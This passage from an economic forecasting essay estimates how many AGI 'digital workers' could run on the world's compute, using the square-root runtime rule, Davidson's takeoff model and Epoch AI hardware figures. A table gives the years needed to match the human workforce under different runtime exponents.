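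But that guess of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per worker does not change with the size of the training run. Under the square-root rule, a model from such a small run would itself be small, and the same cluster could run about 8 million workers at ten tokens per second each. The two methods agree for training runs of around 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The rule gives more workers than the fixed guess for smaller runs and fewer for larger ones. Davidson's warning therefore applies mainly if a small model has to make up for its size with long reasoning. If it needed 100 times as many tokens per task, the 8 million workers would shrink to 80,000.

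The count can also affect when AGI arrives. With Davidson's best guesses, the world could run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time anyone trained one. Developers could use much of that compute earlier by giving a less capable model more time to think. Davidson suggests that 100 times the thinking time might make up for a training run ten times too small. He finds that including this tradeoff brings the best-guess date for full automation forward by about five years.

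If running an AGI takes as much compute as the square-root rule implies for a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP, the spare compute is about 130 times smaller. At Davidson's exchange rate, that is equivalent to roughly a tenfold reduction in training compute. Effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year in Davidson's simplest calculation, so the loss would equal around two years of growth. The net loss would be smaller, because under the rule a model trained with a tenth of the compute also needs only about a third as much compute per token to run.

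### When the count matters for the whole economy

Even the 50 million workers projected for OpenAI at the end of 2026 would equal only 1.4% of the world's workforce of about 3.6 billion.

A company whose AI could do any remote job could rent chips in addition to using its own. It could outbid almost everyone else for cloud computing, since it could turn each extra chip into paid work. Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025. That was 18 times as many as OpenAI was using to run models. If all of them had run digital workers, with the same computing power per worker as OpenAI's, there would have been about 230 million workers, equal to 6% of the human workforce.

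How soon that number could reach 3.6 billion depends heavily on the exponent. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows by a factor of 3.4 a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, F grows by a factor of 4^a, and the number of workers by 3.4 ÷ 4^a. Starting from 230 million at the end of 2025, matching the world's workforce would take:

| Runtime exponent | Yearly growth in workers | Years to match the workforce | Years if work takes ten times the tokens |
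|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 times | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 times | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 5.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 times | 11 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.85 times | never | never |

With an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, it would take almost six years longer to have enough chips, twice Davidson's median estimate for the whole of takeoff. These projections don't cover whether AI could do the work. They also assume that every company runs its largest and newest model for everything, so the later dates apply mainly to work that smaller models cannot do.

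A chip shortage would raise the price of AI work long before chips ran out. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's debugging for $1 to $10. The engineer might cost $50 to $100. If a later model needed 100 times as much compute for the same work and chips got no cheaper, it would cost $100 to $1,000, and a company would do better to keep the engineer for most such tasks.
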